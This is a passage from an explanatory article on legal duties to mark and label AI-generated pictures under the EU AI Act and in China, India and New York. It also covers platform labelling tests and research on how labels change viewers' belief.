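The same fact makes the companies that run the tools and platforms the easiest to regulate. X could change Grok within two weeks, whereas police would have needed years to trace the people who had used it. Neither a duty to remove images nor a restriction on Grok affects someone who makes pictures on a private computer and shows them to a few friends. Britain's offence of creating such a picture covers that person, but it can be enforced only if someone finds out.

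## Disclosure duties for AI-generated pictures

X cut the abuse on its public feed by changing its own tool, and the newest disclosure laws similarly make toolmakers responsible for labels. Israel, France and Norway made advertisers responsible for disclosing altered bodies. The European Union, China and India now also require companies that provide image generators to mark their output. New York keeps the duty on advertisers but applies it to AI-generated people.

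### The EU's two duties

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets separate duties for providers and deployers. A provider is a company that offers an AI system under its own name, wherever it is based and whether or not it charges. Providers must mark every picture their systems produce in a form that software can read, and must make available a tool that detects the mark. A deployer is a business, public body or professional that uses such a system. Deployers must tell viewers when a picture is a "deep fake", in a way they can see without any tool. OpenAI is a provider, an advertising agency that uses its image generator is a deployer, and someone who uses it to make a birthday card at home is neither.

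The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list the harms that the duties should reduce: impersonation, deception, misinformation, large-scale manipulation, fraud, and damage to elections and public trust. These are mostly the fears about trust and voting that followed Photoshop. The list omits body dissatisfaction, the harm behind the French and Norwegian labels. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can definitively interpret the Act.

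An amendment adopted shortly before the marking deadline gave providers until 2 December 2026 to mark the output of systems already on the EU market before August. Newer systems had to comply at once, and the amendment did not postpone the visible label for deep fakes. Ball (2026) pointed out in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most of the image generators people used in the summer belonged to the older group. Nobody has to go back and label pictures made before 2 August.

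National market surveillance authorities enforce the duties, together with the Commission's AI Office, which supervises systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms. An agency with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000. The EU has started much better than Israel did, although Israel's law also formally named an enforcer.

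Labelling an illegal picture as AI-generated does not make it legal. The EU's ban on nudifier apps took effect on 2 December and carries fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, also covers systems built for other purposes if they lack adequate safeguards and sexual images made without consent are a foreseeable result, so it could apply to a chatbot such as Grok.

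### Which pictures the EU rules cover

The Act uses "deep fake" much more broadly than most people do, to mean AI-generated or AI-manipulated content that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. The generated woman in the swimsuit advertisement is therefore a deep fake if viewers would take her for a real model, even though Norway's label law does not cover her.

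Whether a picture would mislead depends on the people likely to see it, including children and older people, and the deployer need not intend to deceive them. A generated picture that makes a product look better than it is counts as a deep fake. The robot puppy videos that the British regulator banned would probably have needed a visible label if AI made them. A generated sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deep fake, and neither are mice arguing about cheese in an advertisement.

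Small changes are mostly exempt. Advertisers can use AI to replace a background for aesthetic reasons without a visible label, as long as the result does not mislead people about the product. The swimsuit company could probably give its beach a blue sky, but a hotel on the same beach would risk misleading its guests.

The machine-readable mark has its own exemption for "standard editing" and other changes that do not substantially alter a picture, such as removing dust or red-eye and obscuring backgrounds. AP forbids its photographers to remove red-eye or blur a background, so a picture could break AP's rules without needing a mark in Europe. Altering someone's body shape or skin colour, or substantially modifying a face, does require a mark.

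The Commission moved this line during drafting. The Norwegian lawyers Vanebo and Jøsendal (2026) described the May 2026 draft in *Plikten i AI Act til å merke kunstig generert innhold* ("The duty in the AI Act to mark artificially generated content"). That draft would have required marks on pictures with blurred faces and on black-and-white photographs coloured by software. It gave turning a grey sky blue as an example of an extreme change. The July text exempts both blurring and colouring, and drops the sky example. That seems sensible, because a newspaper that blurs a child's face is protecting the child, and a mark would put her picture in the same class as a fabricated one.

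The EU rule places the duty of visible disclosure on the deployer, meaning whoever decides how to use the AI. A company that commissions an advertisement and leaves decisions about AI to its agency is not a deployer, so it has some reason not to ask whether the agency used AI. France, by contrast, requires advertisers to find out whether anyone has altered the models in pictures they buy.

### The code of practice

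The Act does not specify which marks to use. The Commission had independent experts write a voluntary code, which it published on 10 June 2026 and later judged adequate for showing compliance. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) predicted the code would become an important reference point. Companies that don't sign it must show by other means that they comply, and the Commission says national authorities will judge their methods individually.

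According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the code generally calls for providers to combine several kinds of mark, including signed data attached to the file and an invisible watermark. No single technique is good enough. A watermark in the pixels can survive a screenshot, which strips attached data, but it holds much less data.

The European Commission (2026) listed 266 organisations as signatories by 18 November. Of these, 103 signed the part on marking and 219 the part on visible labels, so 56 signed both. The providers that signed include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Adobe, Midjourney and Grok's owner xAI are not on the list, although they may comply without signing. Several advertising agencies signed the part on labels, but L'Oréal did not.

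Deployers can use an optional set of EU icons that distinguish pictures generated entirely by AI from those AI only modified. They are more informative than Norway's single mark for every change. In user tests, people recognised the basic icon better when a word such as "modified" appeared beside it, according to CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content*.

### China, India and New York

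China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other government bodies. The measures require a visible label and an implicit one in the file's data. A national standard requires lettering on a picture to be at least 5 per cent as tall as the picture's shortest side is long, or 54 pixels if that side is 1,080 pixels.

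Chinese platforms must also check for labels. If a file's metadata identifies a picture as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers so. If the metadata doesn't show this but the user declares that the picture is generated, the platform must say that it may be. If there is neither but the platform finds other traces of AI, it must label the picture as suspected of being AI-generated. These labels give viewers a rough idea of how good the evidence is. Nobody may maliciously remove, forge or hide a label. The rules leave one large gap, because a company may supply a generated picture without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, and the company keeps a record for at least six months.

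India's February 2026 amendment to its rules for online platforms covers pictures, sound and video created or altered with "a computer resource" so that a person or event looks real. That phrase is wider than AI and could include a skilful composite made in ordinary Photoshop. The rules exempt routine editing done in good faith. Tools that produce such material must label it prominently and embed a permanent record of its origin where that is technically feasible. Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, take technical steps to check the answer, and label synthetic uploads. The government's draft required labels to cover at least 10 per cent of a picture, compared with 7 per cent in Israel and Norway, but the final rules dropped that minimum.

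New York's law, in force since June 2026, is the narrowest. Advertisers must conspicuously disclose when they know an advertisement contains a "synthetic performer", a computer-made figure that seems to be a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. The law exempts advertisements for films, games and similar works if the figure appears in the work in the same way.

| Rule | Trigger | Duty | Checker | Sanction |
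|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, provider | An AI system generated or substantially altered a picture | Add a machine-readable mark and offer a detector | National authorities and the AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |
| EU, deployer | A professional used AI to make a picture that falsely looks authentic | Tell viewers visibly | National authorities | The same |
| China | AI generated the picture | Generator adds visible and hidden labels; platform checks for them | Platforms, under the internet regulator and other authorities | Penalties under existing laws |
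| India | Someone used a computer to make a false person or event look real | Tool labels the picture; large platforms ask users and verify | Platforms, under the government | Loss of legal protection for what users post |
| New York | An advertiser knowingly used a synthetic performer | Disclose it conspicuously | No inspectorate of its own | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |

Setting the swimsuit advertisement against these rules shows how much still depends on technique.

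| Picture in the advertisement | Norway's retouching mark | EU hidden mark | EU visible label | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waist slimmed with ordinary software | Yes | No | No | No |
| Waist slimmed with an AI tool | Yes | Yes | Only if it misleads viewers | No |
| Digital double of the real model | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if it passes for a photograph | No |
| AI-generated woman | No | Yes | Yes, if she passes for real | Yes |

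A teenager might see almost the same body in all four pictures. Norway's law covers the first two and New York's only the last. The EU's rules leave out the first, so a retoucher who slims the waist by hand avoids the mark that using an AI tool would bring. The EU duties also would not have applied to the slowed-down recording of Kamala Harris or the cut speech by Rahul Gandhi, because both needed only ordinary editing. Nor would they apply to a genuine war photograph with a false caption. India's wording comes closer to covering the Harris and Gandhi recordings.

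### Whether the marks reach viewers

A mark helps only if it is still there when someone sees the picture. The EU guidelines do not treat a platform as a deployer when it only carries other people's pictures. They "strongly" encourage platforms to preserve the marks, but Article 50 does not require it. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce risks such as disinformation, and marks could help them do that. China and India put the duty directly on platforms.

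Two tests in 2025 suggest that encouragement is not enough. The publication *Indicator* posted AI-generated and AI-edited material 516 times on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled about 30 per cent of the posts, and Google and Meta often failed to label material made with their own tools. *The Washington Post* uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora, which carried content credentials, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a notice in its description.

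Both tests came before the EU duties applied, when the companies had promised labels but no European law required marks, so platforms may do better now. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, wrote that Meta had been working on labels since February 2024, which means the company had had well over a year when *Indicator* tested it. Signing the code is evidence that Meta intends to follow it, but somebody would have to repeat the tests to find out whether signing has changed what viewers see.

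People can also use a detector themselves. The Act says that viewers must get the information by the time they are first exposed to a picture. For hidden marks, the European Commission takes this to mean the moment somebody opens the detection tool to check a picture. Ball objected that a provider can comply in full while a friend who receives the picture in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. She is right about the friend, who must already be suspicious for the mark to help.

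For now, providers can also rely on their own detectors. Meta's research demo shows whether an image came from Meta's AI. Massin (2026) described Google's watermark, SynthID, in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* and said the company was working with OpenAI, Apple, Nvidia and others on transparency tools. Until such tools can read one another's marks, a person checking an image may need to try several. The guidelines call for detectors that work together and ideally run on a person's own device.

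Hidden marks are much more useful to a picture desk. Editors at an agency such as ANP cannot compare every incoming picture with its original, but software could check all of them for marks. Hidden marks also help authorities. In Norway, a regulator who suspects retouching has to ask for the original file, whereas an EU inspector who finds a generator's mark in an unlabelled advertisement already has evidence of AI use. This is the biggest improvement on the retouching laws. However, a missing mark doesn't show that a picture was made without AI, because a forger can run a generator on a private computer and delete the step that adds the mark.

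### What AI labels do to belief

Experiments on AI labels ask whether people believe a claim or change their opinion, rather than how they feel about their own bodies.

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. Some labels described how the image was made, and others warned that it could mislead. All of the labels made people less likely to believe the posts' claims, but those that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or otherwise engage with the posts.

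Labeling a message as AI-generated may not make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues had 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly all participants who were told that an AI or a human expert had written the message believed the label, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. The study tested only text, and pictures may work differently because they appear to record events. Still, a political advertisement often combines a generated picture with an argument, and the label applies only to the picture.

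*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants. People watched a deepfake of somebody confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, then answered questions about the person's guilt. Some were specifically warned beforehand that the video was fake. The confession still influenced the answers of most people who had been warned, including people who said they believed the warning. The study could not fully rule out that some participants gave the answers they thought the experimenters wanted, but the result fits the experiments with labels on retouched photographs of models.

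A label can also make people doubt true material. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested headlines with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated labeled headlines as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The drop was about a third as large as the one caused by labeling a headline false. Readers took the label to mean that an AI had written the whole headline. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that general warnings also made people doubt genuine political videos, without making them any better at spotting fakes.

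Studies of AI labels mostly consist of single sessions with strangers' posts, so researchers have little evidence on how people respond after seeing thousands of labels. People may learn to read them more precisely or stop noticing them. So far, labels seem to make people somewhat more sceptical, but this includes doubting some true material, and a vivid fake still leaves an impression.

### The unlabelled picture

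A label law also changes how people see unlabelled pictures. Suppose, with invented figures, that a feed shows 10,000 pictures, 3,000 of them AI-generated, and that nobody labels a genuine photograph by mistake.

| | 10% of generated pictures labelled | 95% labelled | 95% marked, but platforms show a label on 30% of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, labelled | 300 | 2,850 | 855 |
| Generated, unlabelled | 2,700 | 150 | 2,145 |
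| Genuine | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Chance that an unlabelled picture is generated | 28% | 2% | 23% |

When 10 per cent of generated pictures are labelled, a missing label gives viewers almost no information, because it lowers the chance that a picture is generated only from 30 to 28 per cent. The last column shows why platforms matter so much, since viewers are little better off there than in the first column even though generators do almost everything right.

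When 95 per cent of generated pictures are labelled, an unlabelled picture is probably genuine, and sensible viewers will treat it that way. But if 50 of the 3,000 generated pictures come from people who want to deceive and always remove the label, their share of the unlabelled generated pictures rises from a tiny fraction in the first column to a third in the second. Viewers now trust unlabelled pictures much more, even though such a picture is slightly more likely than before to come from one of these people (50 in 7,150 compared with 50 in 9,700).

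Experiments suggest that people do draw this inference. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) attached warnings to some false headlines and found that people then judged false headlines without warnings to be more accurate. Still, 95 per cent is better than 10 per cent, because viewers are right far more often and many people who publish unlabelled pictures today are careless rather than dishonest. But the benefit is greatest for harmless pictures and least for a fake released just before an election. For such a fake, knowing who published it and whether they can produce the original is more useful.

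The missing Israeli notices posed a similar problem. A company can partly solve it for AI-generated pictures by counting how many its system produced and how many it marked, but it can't count pictures from other systems.

### Advertisers and their critics

Advertisers' main objection is that disclosure should depend on whether a picture misleads, not on how it was made. The British trade's voluntary guide follows this principle. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, an American trade group, also follows it in its 2026 framework, which calls for disclosure when AI could materially mislead consumers about what is authentic or whom they are seeing. Advertisers argue that viewers would stop reading notices if every advertisement with a generated background carried one. Unlike New York's rule, the EU's visible label requirement largely meets the advertisers' objection, because it applies only to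 pictures that falsely appear authentic.

A second objection is that labels discredit honest work. In 2024 photographers complained that Meta was labelling real photographs "Made with AI" because of small corrections made with an AI tool in Photoshop. Meta changed the wording to "AI info". The complaint was fair, and the experiments with headlines show that such a label can lower belief in something true. The EU's separate icons for generated and modified pictures are better than Meta's vaguer wording, if people learn the difference.

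The trade publication Kom24 has reported that advertisers in Norway and elsewhere in Europe are unsure which rules apply to AI-generated advertising. A company selling in Oslo, Paris and New York may need a different notice in each city for essentially the same picture.

Campaigners reply that viewers have a right to know, whether or not anyone uses the picture to cheat them out of money. But that right is a weak basis for the rule if the aim is to protect body image, since knowing about the retouching did little to help women in the earlier experiments.

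The case for New York's rule has more to do with jobs. SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, backed it because an advertiser that generates a model does not hire one. The label acts as a deterrent to replacing people, much as Norway's authority hopes its mark will discourage retouching. But the $1,000 penalty for a first violation may well be lower than the fee the advertiser saves.
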